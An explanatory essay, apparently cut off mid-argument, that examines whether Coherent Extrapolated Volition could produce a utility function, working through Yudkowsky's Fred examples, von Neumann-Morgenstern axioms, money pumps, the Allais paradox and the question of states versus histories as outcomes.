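# Whether Coherent Extrapolated Volition Can Yield a Utility Function

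## What Coherent Extrapolated Volition asks for, and where a utility function comes in

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposal that a very capable artificial intelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had reflected further. This may differ a good deal from what they ask for today. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

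People who discuss CEV often also assume that a utility function could represent what a person would want after all this reflecting. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An AI with such a rule would have a complete target. It is an open question whether one person's idealised wants have that form, and a separate question whether everybody's wants would agree.

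### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he is asking for box A.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A would be a mistake. Fred would be disappointed and would later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and only guessed that this was A. If he had known one simple fact, he would have chosen B. These reasons all favor box B, but in other cases they can conflict. Someone might be happier never learning a painful truth about their family, yet choose to learn it if they knew everything. A definition of volition has to rely on one of these reasons or find a way to combine them.

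In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and he must decide what the code of a safe and beneficial AI should look like. He would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and might have to become smarter. Yudkowsky grants that different possible future Freds would write different code, and probably different AIs. Still, some of Fred's present wishes carry over directly. He does not know what paperclips are, but he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them.

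The AI can't observe Fred's volition directly, so it needs a procedure for working it out, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic". The dynamic uses knowledge of Fred's brain and whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond, to produce an interpretation of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure a "dynamic" doesn't guarantee that it finds what Fred wants. For example, someone could give that name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the movement of its leaves.

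The idealising conditions describe how the dynamic should change a person. The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more". For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. The condition "were more the people we wished we were" applies to Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred in him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" means that the dynamic should extrapolate a person who goes on living among other people, because the person who would emerge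 from years alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to that person's volition.

Under the rest of the definition, the AI should act only where the extrapolated wishes agree, and the person's own wishes should govern how they are extrapolated. So the dynamic determines whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it determines what that volition is.

The version for a single person is shorter. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, lists greater knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. It leaves out the social condition, which makes the one-person question simpler but perhaps less realistic, because people mostly work out their values with other people.

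### Lotteries, histories and numbers

Asking whether the end product could be a utility function requires knowing what the outcomes are. In the strongest version of the assumption, they are world-histories, which describe everything that happens in a world from its beginning to its end, if it has one. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function gives each outcome a real number so that the person ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

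Suppose three histories differ only in what becomes of Fred. In one he sails away and becomes a great navigator, and his utility function gives it 10. In another he stays at home and fishes, which gets 6. In the last he drowns on the voyage, which gets 0. If the voyage has a 70 per cent chance of success, its average utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and Fred should sail. At 50 per cent the average is 5 and he should stay. The 6 not only ranks staying at home between the other two histories but also fixes the chance of success, 60 per cent, at which Fred would be indifferent. If staying at home got 1 instead, the ranking would be the same, but Fred would sail at any chance of success above 10 per cent.

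Yudkowsky has his own terms for the ways an extrapolation can go badly. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them, but they are useful here because each refers to a different kind of problem for a utility function.

"Spread" is unpredictability in the extrapolated volition. For example, you might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or too hard to calculate. Applied to Fred, spread could mean that he assigns a utility of 6 to staying at home in half of his possible reflective futures and 8 in the other half. He has a valid utility function in every future, but the voyage with a 70 per cent chance of success has a utility of 7, so he prefers it to staying at home only in the first half.

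Yudkowsky uses "muddle" to mean self-contradiction. His example is a person who would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get one. If Fred prefers the sea whenever he is at home and home whenever he is at sea, he has no fixed ranking for a utility function to represent. More reflection might or might not resolve this.

"Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance, he would find the answer incomprehensible. An arbitrarily exact utility function could exist at any distance, but at long distance it is unclear whether Fred has any reason to regard it as his.

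### The CEV hypothesis and three others

The assumption that reflection ends in a utility function usually goes unstated. The pseudonymous forum writer Grue_Slinky (2019) named it the CEV hypothesis in *What are we assuming about utility functions?*. The hypothesis is that, for a given human H, "there exists some utility function V" such that if H gets "the appropriate time/resources for reflection", then "H's values would converge to V".

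This wording puts the person before the function, so each person may have a different V. The word "appropriate" is a weak point because whenever someone's reflection failed to converge, a defender could say it was the wrong sort of reflection, and no evidence could count against the hypothesis. The wording also leaves open what V takes as input and whether anyone could calculate V.

We can make the hypothesis trivially true by assigning 1 to whatever history actually happens and 0 to all the others. Fred then maximises utility no matter what he does, even when he opens the empty box. Grue_Slinky, writing about machines, acknowledges that one can trivially model seemingly anything as a utility maximiser. But nobody could use such a function to work out what Fred would choose if his options were different. For the hypothesis to have any content, V must match a reflective Fred's ranking of lotteries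 over histories that never happen.

Grue_Slinky also describes three other hypotheses. The AGI utility hypothesis is that the first artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, will behave as if it is maximising some utility function. The ASI utility hypothesis is that as AI improves well beyond human level, into superintelligence, it will behave more and more like a utility maximiser, unless it already does. The human utility hypothesis is the modest claim that, for AI safety research, utility functions are often a useful model of people's current preferences, even though people in some experiments hardly seem to pursue goals at all.

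Researchers who accept one of these hypotheses tend to accept the others, but Grue_Slinky thinks the arguments connecting them are somewhat tenuous, and one can be true while another is false. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits those choices, so if most human preferences were like this, the human utility hypothesis would be false. The CEV hypothesis would still be true if the same people, on seeing the circle, settled permanently on onions, and the rest of their values settled in the same way.

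A utility function can also be useful for predicting someone's choices even if their values would never converge. An economist might use a simple one to predict a shopper's weekly purchases very well. Given a thousand years to think, that same shopper might keep switching between two views of what makes a life good, without ever settling on one.

One can also accept a claim about machines without accepting the corresponding claim about people. One commenter on Grue_Slinky's post thought it reasonable to believe that humans are "just hopeless" but that consistent valuation prevails among AI systems as they become more capable. Another accepted both of the AI hypotheses but rejected the human one, and worried that CEV might be impossible, depending on how much of a person's identity has to survive the extrapolation. Conversely, every person's values might settle into a utility function even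 if the most powerful AI were a collection of tools with no overall aim.

Even the two AI hypotheses can differ. Pressure towards consistency may grow with capability, so early systems might be only partly consistent, as people are, and later ones almost perfectly consistent. The reverse is logically possible, though Grue_Slinky would be surprised to meet anyone who expected it. The first general AI might maximise an explicit score, while its successors might work like committees whose members disagree.

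So the CEV hypothesis needs its own support. Observations of AI systems are little evidence for or against it. Experiments that catch people contradicting themselves do not refute it, because it concerns the values that would remain after people noticed their contradictions. A commenter on the post argued for the hypothesis on the grounds that utility theory describes what a person can coherently value on reflection, and that a family of theorems gives some reason to expect idealised values to obey it. Prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, fits the experiments better, but the commenter saw no similar argument that anyone should be happy to have their preferences represented that way. The case for a utility function therefore depends on the theorems and on whether a reflective person would accept their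 axioms.

### One person's values and everyone's

Grue_Slinky mentions a stronger claim, that all humans would converge to about the same values, but leaves it off the list because it has no bearing on whether utility functions are relevant. That seems right. Two people might each have a precise utility function and still disagree on almost everything. Humanity could also converge on values that no utility function represents, because everyone ended up unable to rank liberty against security.

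Grue_Slinky also describes the stronger claim as consistent with Yudkowsky's original vision. The 2004 text gives that only limited support. Yudkowsky offers reasons why people's wishes might cohere, and he expects some disagreements to dissolve once people know more. But he thinks a grand unifying moral theory is quite unlikely to exist, and he lists "humanity did not want anything coherent" among the possible results. Arbital states more plainly that different people probably do not embody the same implicit moral questions, so Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree.

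Strictly, one person's idealised wants are an extrapolated volition, and the word "coherent" is added when an AI has to act on the results. But many writers use "CEV" loosely for what a single idealised person would want, and the CEV hypothesis takes its name from this usage.

### Does CEV itself call for a utility function?

The entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, last edited in April 2026, briefly describes how CEV would work. An AI predicts what idealised people would want, finds the desires that converge, and uses this dynamic to "generate the AI's utility function". Readers who meet CEV through a summary like this will naturally suppose that the procedure is meant to produce a utility function.

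The original document contains no such step. Yudkowsky mentions utility functions several times, mostly in describing how an AI could go wrong. In the most relevant passage, he uses one to explain why a short list of moral principles would fail. He represents human values as a sum of hundreds of components (U1, U2, U3 and so on), one for each psychological drive. A programmer who copied only the first ten, even quite well, would lose the rest. Yudkowsky notes that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions", and that choosing this formalism already implies some mismatch with people's actual decisions, but he calls the mismatch minor and keeps using the formalism for illustration.

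He also describes an output much less definite than a number for every history. CEV is a first step, meant to find out what people want to happen next. The answer might be a new superintelligence, or it might not be an AI at all but a legislative procedure or a constitution. He says the extrapolation covers a spread of possibilities, and allows that no definite answer may exist even in principle. He guesses that people would want the system to satisfice (to find something good enough across that spread) rather than maximise.

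One of Yudkowsky's examples shows that he was not thinking of CEV as a plain calculation of expected utility. Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that our very distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. If an AI simply averaged over what those selves might value, it would have a strong reason to fill the world with cheesecake. Yudkowsky thinks the 80 per cent probability may not be a good reason to do that, though it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He wants incomprehensible instructions to lose force with distance much faster than incomprehensible warnings do. Later in the same document, however, he says these rules might or might not belong in the first version, so they cannot settle on their own whether CEV can yield a utility function.

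The later articles on Arbital mostly agree with this reading. According to Arbital, no coherent utility function matches the choices of the person with the circular pizza preferences, but one could still help them. One could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person takes, measure which slice they enjoy most, or explain the circle to them and ask what they would like done about it. One could also let them choose and just make sure that the pizza is not poisonous. Arbital's list of unhelpful responses includes refusing to deal with them because their preferences do not form a utility function.

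Arbital's companion article on extrapolated volition comes closer to the assumption. It identifies what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with the result of a "logical function" over possible states of the world, and compares this to counting the apples on a table. The number of apples is a fact even if nobody looks, and a pill that changed your opinion about it would not change the number. But a function over worlds need not be a utility function. For example, a function that only sorted worlds into acceptable and unacceptable would fit the description but give no guidance about a gamble between two acceptable worlds.

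The LessWrong wiki entry quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, and keep options open where reflection could reach more than one conclusion. The word does not mean that an extrapolated volition must be coherent, so it does not supply the missing premise either.

Other researchers have made the utility function an explicit goal. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong presents a research agenda in which an AI infers a person's preferences and combines them into a utility function. Such a project can succeed only if an adequate function exists. CEV can do without one, but it then lacks a single scale for comparing any two plans and needs some other rule for choosing between them.

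### Four questions in one

Asking whether CEV "yields a utility function" for a person runs several questions together, and an answer to one may leave the rest untouched.

The utility function exists if and only if enough reflection would leave the person with a consistent ranking of every lottery over histories.

The utility function may not be unique enough to guide choice, since Fred would write a different AI in each of his possible futures. How much this matters depends on the decision. If a hundred different functions all rank a solar system of paperclips last, they are good enough for rejecting that outcome, but they may be useless for deciding whether Fred should sail.

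A utility function can exist mathematically even if no program can calculate its values, and a world-history that never ends is hard to give a program as input. This matters because, according to Arbital, programmers have to give an AI "an actual computable question" and not merely a word like "right".

A utility function may be hard to derive from a person, even if the right function exists and a program can compute it. A commenter on Grue_Slinky's post loves their children and likes chocolate, but admits to being much more likely, at any given moment, to be fed up with the children than with the chocolate. Because the greater preference is the less consistent one here, an AI that treated consistency as a sign of importance would badly misjudge what this parent values.

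## How consistent preferences produce a utility function

The main support for the CEV hypothesis is a theorem that goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences between lotteries obey a few rules, called axioms, the person ranks lotteries as if calculating the average of some utility function for each one. The person doesn't have to know the function or do any arithmetic, because the function only describes preferences they already have.

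### The axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms. Here is how they apply to Fred, who might become a great navigator, stay at home and fish, or drown.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, Fred either prefers one or finds them equally good. But it is hard to say whether two more people learning to read is better or worse than two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that a rational person must have an answer.

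Transitivity means that if Fred likes navigating at least as much as fishing, and fishing at least as much as drowning, then he likes navigating at least as much as drowning.

Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good to Fred as the middle one. He therefore has to accept some risk of drowning for the chance to become a navigator. Many people who say they would not accept any probability of death for a chance of $10 would probably still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might hit them. But the axiom fails for anyone who gives one value absolute priority over another.

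Independence means that adding the same possibility to two options should not change how Fred ranks them. Suppose he would rather stay at home than take a voyage with an even chance of success. He then learns of a 10 per cent chance that an earthquake will kill him tonight, whatever he decides. He should still prefer to stay at home, because the earthquake adds the same history, with the same probability, to both options.

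The theorem also needs an assumption about lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. If a coin toss decides whether Fred boards a ship with a 70 per cent chance of success or one with a 50 per cent chance, he must treat this as a single voyage with a 60 per cent chance. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this as a fifth axiom, called Reduction. A gambler who enjoys suspense need not violate Reduction if the outcomes are complete histories, because those histories include the suspense.

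Now take a lottery that gives history h₁ with probability p₁, h₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its expected utility is

EU = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

According to the theorem, Fred's preferences obey the axioms if and only if some function u represents them, meaning that he likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. This matters for CEV because if a fully reflective Fred still broke one of the axioms, no such function could represent his preferences.

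The encyclopedia states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes, but there may be infinitely many possible histories. The same construction works for any number of histories, as long as each lottery involves only finitely many of them. Extending the theorem to lotteries over infinitely many histories requires further assumptions.

### Finding Fred's numbers

The previous section simply gave Fred's histories the numbers 10, 6 and 0. We can obtain such numbers from his preferences by a method called calibration.

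We give the worst history, drowning, a utility of 0, and the best, becoming a navigator, a utility of 1. We then ask Fred whether he would rather stay at home or take a voyage that makes him a navigator with probability p and otherwise drowns him. He sails at p = 0.9 but stays at home at p = 0.2. By trying values in between, we find that he is indifferent at p = 0.6, so staying at home has a utility of 0.6.

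In this procedure, completeness means that Fred has an answer for every p. Continuity means that he is indifferent at some p, and independence means that there is only one such p, because raising the chance of the better history always improves the gamble.

Independence also extends the measurement to lotteries that Fred has never considered. Suppose one gives him a 50 per cent chance of staying at home, a 20 per cent chance of becoming a navigator and a 30 per cent chance of drowning. Since staying at home is exactly as good to him as a voyage with a 60 per cent chance of success, we can replace it with that voyage. His total chance of becoming a navigator is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5, and otherwise he drowns. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.5. The core of the proof is that we can reduce every lottery over the three histories to a gamble between the best and the worst in this way,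 and Fred prefers whichever gives him the better chance of the best.

Histories outside the original range fit on the same scale. Suppose Fred would find it even worse for his whole village to drown. If he is indifferent between drowning alone and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of becoming a navigator and a 25 per cent chance of losing the village, the loss of the village must have a utility of −3, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0.

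The choice of 0 and 1 for the two reference histories was arbitrary. The encyclopedia gives a second scale, u′ = 4u + 1, on which Fred's three histories get 1, 3.4 and 5. A voyage with a 70 per cent chance of success then has an expected utility of 3.8, which is still more than 3.4, and Fred is still indifferent at 60 per cent. Any function that represents the same preferences has the form au + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. The utility function is therefore said to be unique up to scale and zero point.

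Any other change to the numbers can change which gambles Fred prefers, even if it keeps the histories in the same order. For example, squaring the original numbers would lower the value of staying at home from 0.6 to 0.36, and Fred would then sail at even odds.

The free choice of scale makes it hard to compare two utility functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two people could rank every lottery identically even though one sees the options as ranging from living hell to a dream come true, and the other sees them as ranging from bad to quite bad. The same problem arises if Fred's reflection could lead him to either of two utility functions. An AI cannot simply average them, because his preferences in each future do not show whether a unit of utility in one equals a unit in the other. The AI would need a further rule for putting them on a common scale.

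### Why reflection might lead to the axioms

The theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms, so it supports the CEV hypothesis only if reflection would make a person's preferences satisfy them. The commenter who defended the hypothesis under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* also cited demonstrations that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money, but later admitted that they did not fully accept the arguments.

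The best-known demonstration is the money pump, which exploits circular preferences. In Arbital's pizza example, a diner willingly trades a mushroom slice for pineapple, then the pineapple for onions. Since they also prefer mushrooms to onions, they will pay a cent to trade back. They now have the slice they started with and one cent less. A seller could repeat the trades, but one round is enough to show the problem, since the diner could have kept both the mushroom slice and the cent.

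A reflective diner would presumably notice this, and could give up one of the three preferences, or keep all three and refuse to complete the circle. In a LessWrong discussion involving the user dxu, one participant pointed out that an agent who settles on an entire plan beforehand would not go round the loop repeatedly, since every such plan is strictly worse. It is unclear how an agent with circular preferences would choose among the plans that stop earlier. Even if the diner does give up a preference, the money pump doesn't show which one to drop. Dropping the preference for mushrooms over onions puts onions first, while dropping the one for onions over pineapple puts pineapple first. So the argument could persuade people to have some utility function without determining which.

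Philosophers also disagree about whether circular preferences are always a mistake. Suppose someone compares cars A and B mainly on speed, B and C mainly on safety, and A and C mainly on beauty. Larry Temkin argues that even if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is then no reason to expect A to be better than C. John Broome replies that this pattern, called transitivity, is part of what "better" means. On this view, if the presence of another car changes how good a car is for this buyer, a full description of the option should mention that other car.

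Broome's reply is especially relevant when the outcomes are complete histories. A diner who has gone round the circle ends up with a different history, one that includes three trades and the loss of a cent. If the diner enjoys trading enough to pay for it, they are no worse off by their own standards. This reply defends many people who seem inconsistent, but it also weakens the argument. If we may always redescribe the outcomes so that they differ, no behaviour will ever count as inconsistent. The money pump argument works only against someone who agrees, after reflecting, that the trades themselves were worth nothing.

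### The Allais case

Independence is harder to defend, because thoughtful people violate it and often see no reason to stop. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets for these prizes:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
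| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably win nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth a slightly greater risk.

No utility function over the amounts of money allows both preferences. If L2 is better than L1, we can subtract the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 in both lotteries, which leaves

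0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0).

If L3 is better than L4, subtracting the 66 tickets that pay nothing in both leaves the same inequality with the sign reversed. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in what tickets 35–100 pay, and independence requires Fred to ignore that difference.

The argument that reflection should remove such preferences is again that they cost money. Suppose Fred has them and is about to play L4. He prefers L3, so he pays a cent to throw a switch that changes the game to L3. The organiser then draws a ticket and announces that its number is between 1 and 34. Fred now has 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500, but he could have $2,400 for certain by throwing the switch back. If he prefers the certainty and pays another cent for it, he ends up with $2,400 minus two cents. If the number had been above 34, he would have wasted one cent. Either way, he would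 have been better off leaving the switch alone.

Fred can escape the money pump by deciding at the start to play L3 and then refusing to reconsider. A participant in the discussion with dxu suggested that independence may be special because its money pump exploits the agent's response to new information. Defenders of the money pump therefore need to show that Fred should choose afresh at each point, considering only the options still available, a principle philosophers call decision-tree separability. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book on money pumps, acknowledges that his argument for completeness relies on this principle, which he defends separately.

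This is why it is misleading to say that mathematics alone proves that a person without a utility function will make self-defeating choices. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the theorems usually cited for this claim, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and argues that none of them states that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose an option worse than another available to them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms to a utility function. The connection between breaking the axioms and losing money comes from the money pumps, which have their own assumptions.

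Some people reject independence for a more principled reason. *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational* describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly. If they had to name a city they would choose Boston, but they might like a coin toss even better, because it gives Alice a fair chance. That preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of Boston with something worse cannot be better than Boston. The agent here is the couple, but one person can be divided in a similar way. Someone torn between a life of art and a life of service might want to give each a chance rather than always follow the slightly stronger wish.

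Describing the outcomes more fully can preserve independence here too. "Boston after a fair toss" and "Boston because Bob cared more" are different histories, and a utility function can give them different values. In the Allais case, winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may involve a regret that is absent when Fred was likely to win nothing anyway. So a utility function over complete histories can fit many people whom no utility function over money would fit. But we can then infer much less from their choices between simple gambles, since we would have to know how they felt about everything surrounding the prize.

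### From a good argument to a prediction

Another argument for using a utility function allows that people may remain inconsistent. The commenter who defended the CEV hypothesis suggested that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so an AI loses little by approximating them with a utility function. Grue_Slinky was inclined to agree but asked why an AI would not count as aligned with a person who had absurdly circular preferences if it imitated that person while thinking faster and having more information. The commenter replied that imitation is the wrong goal, since an AI should help you make coffee, not learn to drink it. One might instead judge alignment by whether the AI would disobey requests it understands or fight the person it serves, but inconsistent preferences cause problems for standards like these.

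Even if this is right, it supports only the claim that an engineer may have good reasons to build an AI around an approximate utility function. That function would be partly the engineer's creation, whereas the CEV hypothesis is about the values the person would reach.

The claim that people's preferences would become consistent if they thought for longer is a prediction, whereas the money pumps are arguments about what a person ought to do. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Utility Functions*, human drives are not coherent, and there is no reason to think they would converge to the reliability a utility function requires. That goes too far, because the prospect of paying to end up where you started is some reason to change your mind. But people can understand an argument and remain unmoved. Many who know the Allais case think both that rationality requires independence and that choosing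 L2 and L3 is not irrational. More time to think might make them give up one of these views, but it isn't obvious which.

The arguments seem strongest for transitivity. Few people would defend circular preferences once they noticed them and agreed that nothing else about the options had changed. The case for independence depends a good deal on whether a reflective person would feel bound by earlier plans, and on how fully we describe the outcomes.

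### Where the probabilities come from

The theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given. Two commenters on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* disagreed about whether this disqualifies the theorem as an argument about coherence.

The critic argued that only completeness and the ban on circular preferences are about coherence, and that neither axiom mentions probability. The critic concluded that the "expected" part of expected utility does not come from a need to avoid exploitation. To justify that part, the critic preferred results such as the Dutch book theorems, which show that someone whose betting odds violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. These results derive a person's probabilities from the demand for consistency instead of assuming them.

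The defender replied that independence looks like a coherence condition too, and that assuming some known probabilities does little harm. Fair coins and similar devices can supply those probabilities, which we can use to measure a person's other beliefs. Suppose Fred is indifferent between two bets. One gives him a 60 per cent chance of a new boat and a 40 per cent chance of a new net. The other gives him the boat if it storms tomorrow and the net if it doesn't. If he prefers the boat to the net, he must think the probability of a storm is 60 per cent.

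The critic replied that Fred is certain to lose money by throwing the Allais switch twice only if the stated probabilities are correct. If he believes that throwing the switch changes the odds, he may think both payments are worth making, and whether he is right depends on how the game works. The critic compared this to "statistical arbitrage" in finance, a trade that makes money only if the trader's model is accurate. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management relied on such trades and collapsed in the 1990s.

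The defender accepted that independence is a coherence condition only when the probabilities are objective, or when the person knows they are equal because they come from the same source, but argued that one such source is enough to measure the others. The critic agreed that this works for an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that chooses, since we could offer the choosing part bets of known probability. But not every agent divides this way, and the theorem cannot explain why agents that use probabilities should exist.

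This last objection matters for predicting what kinds of AI will emerge, but it matters less for CEV. We are asking what a reflective person would prefer, so we can stipulate the odds in a hypothetical choice. Fred can consider a voyage with exactly a 60 per cent chance of success even if no real voyage comes with stated odds.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a utility function without assuming probabilities in advance. In his theory, a person ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, going out without an umbrella leads to a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. If the person's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

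But the person has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The problem is worse if the outcomes are complete histories, because Fred would have to evaluate an act that, if it rains tomorrow, results in a history in which tomorrow is dry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries avoid this contradiction, so they suit the CEV hypothesis better, even though their probabilities must be given in advance.

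### Existence without a method

The theorem itself is not in doubt. Jingyuan Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves it in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof covers a finite set of outcomes and shows that the utility function exists and is unique up to scale and zero point.

A computer can check a proof that a function exists without being able to calculate the function. Li describes the approach as constructive and says that it yields explicit computational procedures, but the formalisation assumes that one can always tell whether two real numbers, or two lotteries, are equal. No program can do this in general, because two numbers that agree in their first million decimal places may still differ in the next. Li labels the comparison of lotteries "noncomputable" in the code for this reason. One can still calculate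 expected utilities in simple cases, but the checked proof does not provide a procedure for finding a person's utility function. A computable version of the theorem needs stronger assumptions.

If a perfectly consistent Fred answered our calibration questions, each answer would halve the range of possible utilities, and ten would locate the utility of staying at home to within a thousandth. But we would need to question the Fred who has finished reflecting, and he does not exist. We would also have to repeat the procedure for every history and describe each one to him completely. If his reflective preferences would obey the axioms, the theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but it does not show how to find that function or guarantee that any program could compute it.

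## What the function would take as its input

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes. The outcomes could be states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, or complete histories. Choosing states is the stronger assumption, because it implies that nothing matters except how things stand at that moment.

In a game with several moves, game theorists usually take terminal histories as the input to each player's utility function, as *Consequentialism in dynamic games* explains. In chess, a terminal history is the whole record of the game, not just the final position.

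### Two histories with the same ending

A function that took only the final state as its input would have to value two histories equally if they ended in the same state. Suppose the sea eventually covers Fred's island and washes away every trace of the people who lived there. In one history, they fished and raised children for three hundred years. In another, warlords kept them as slaves for just as long. Almost anyone would prefer the first history, even though the final state is the same. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* similarly argues that you would prevent suffering that has already happened if you could.

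One could instead value every state along the way and add up the values. This handles the case of the warlords, because slavery lowers the value of every earlier state that contains it, but it does not work for promises.

Suppose Fred promises his boat to either Ann or Bea, and later gives it to one of them. All that matters is that he keeps his word, so the two histories in which he does are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. Let the states in which he makes the promise have values p(Ann) and p(Bea), and the states in which he hands over the boat have values g(Ann) and g(Bea). We then need

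p(Ann) + g(Ann) = 1 and p(Bea) + g(Bea) = 1,

p(Ann) + g(Bea) = 0 and p(Bea) + g(Ann) = 0.

The first line adds up to 2 and the second to 0, but both lines contain the same four numbers. So we can't value promise-keeping by valuing snapshots one at a time. Gratitude, loyalty and fair punishment also depend on how one moment relates to another.

If we put Fred's memory of the promise into the later snapshot, the function would reward him for acting on his memory. If a pill then made him falsely remember promising the boat to Bea, giving it to her would count as keeping his word to Ann.

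If the laws of nature are deterministic in both directions, the exact position and motion of every particle after the flood determine everything that happened before it, including the slavery. A function on such complete physical states could take the past into account, but only by reconstructing it first, so it would really be a function on histories.

Using histories makes the set of outcomes much larger. A toy world with ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states, but over ten days it has about 10³⁰ possible histories. The axioms let a utility function assign any number to each history, independently of the others. Critics argue that this much freedom makes having a utility function meaningless.

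### The charge of emptiness

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Such a function can be built from an agent's policy, which lists what the agent would do in every situation it could meet. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always follows the policy, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum, however the world responds.

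A robot might twitch left, right and right again because someone wrote that list at random. A function that gives 1 to this sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences of three twitches makes the robot a perfect maximiser, although the robot is not trying to achieve anything. A function could also fit the diner who trades pizza slices in a circle, by ranking pineapple highest at noon, onions at one o'clock and mushrooms at two.

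The function has to score the whole history, because giving a point for each step that follows the policy doesn't always give the policy the highest score. Suppose a robot's policy is a list of ten steps, and the second is to roll off a cliff, which ends the history. Following the policy earns two points. Refusing to roll off the cliff and then following the other eight steps earns nine, so following the policy does not maximise the robot's points.

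AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's conclusion that consistency is compatible with any behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes Shah's argument as technically sound but missing an important connection between having consistent preferences and pursuing goals. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), broadly agrees with Shah but thinks the issue is more complex than Shah makes it out to be.

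These writers ask whether a capable machine must pursue goals merely because its choices are consistent. But the construction is also a problem for the CEV hypothesis, because it could make the hypothesis trivially true.

### Attempts to exclude the trivial functions

The obvious response is to accept only reasonable utility functions, but it is hard to say which ones are reasonable. The commenter who mentioned past suffering considered three tests of reasonableness and rejected them all.

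We could require the function to be simple, but human values are complicated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they are so complex, and so largely implicit, that no mathematically defined utility function can formalise them. Complexity alone doesn't rule out a utility function, since the axioms allow a function to be as complicated as we like. The paper's better argument is that the mechanisms organisms use to tell good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so they don't add up to one overall calculation. That may well be true of Fred today, but we can't infer from it what he would think after noticing that these mechanisms disagree and considering what to do about it.

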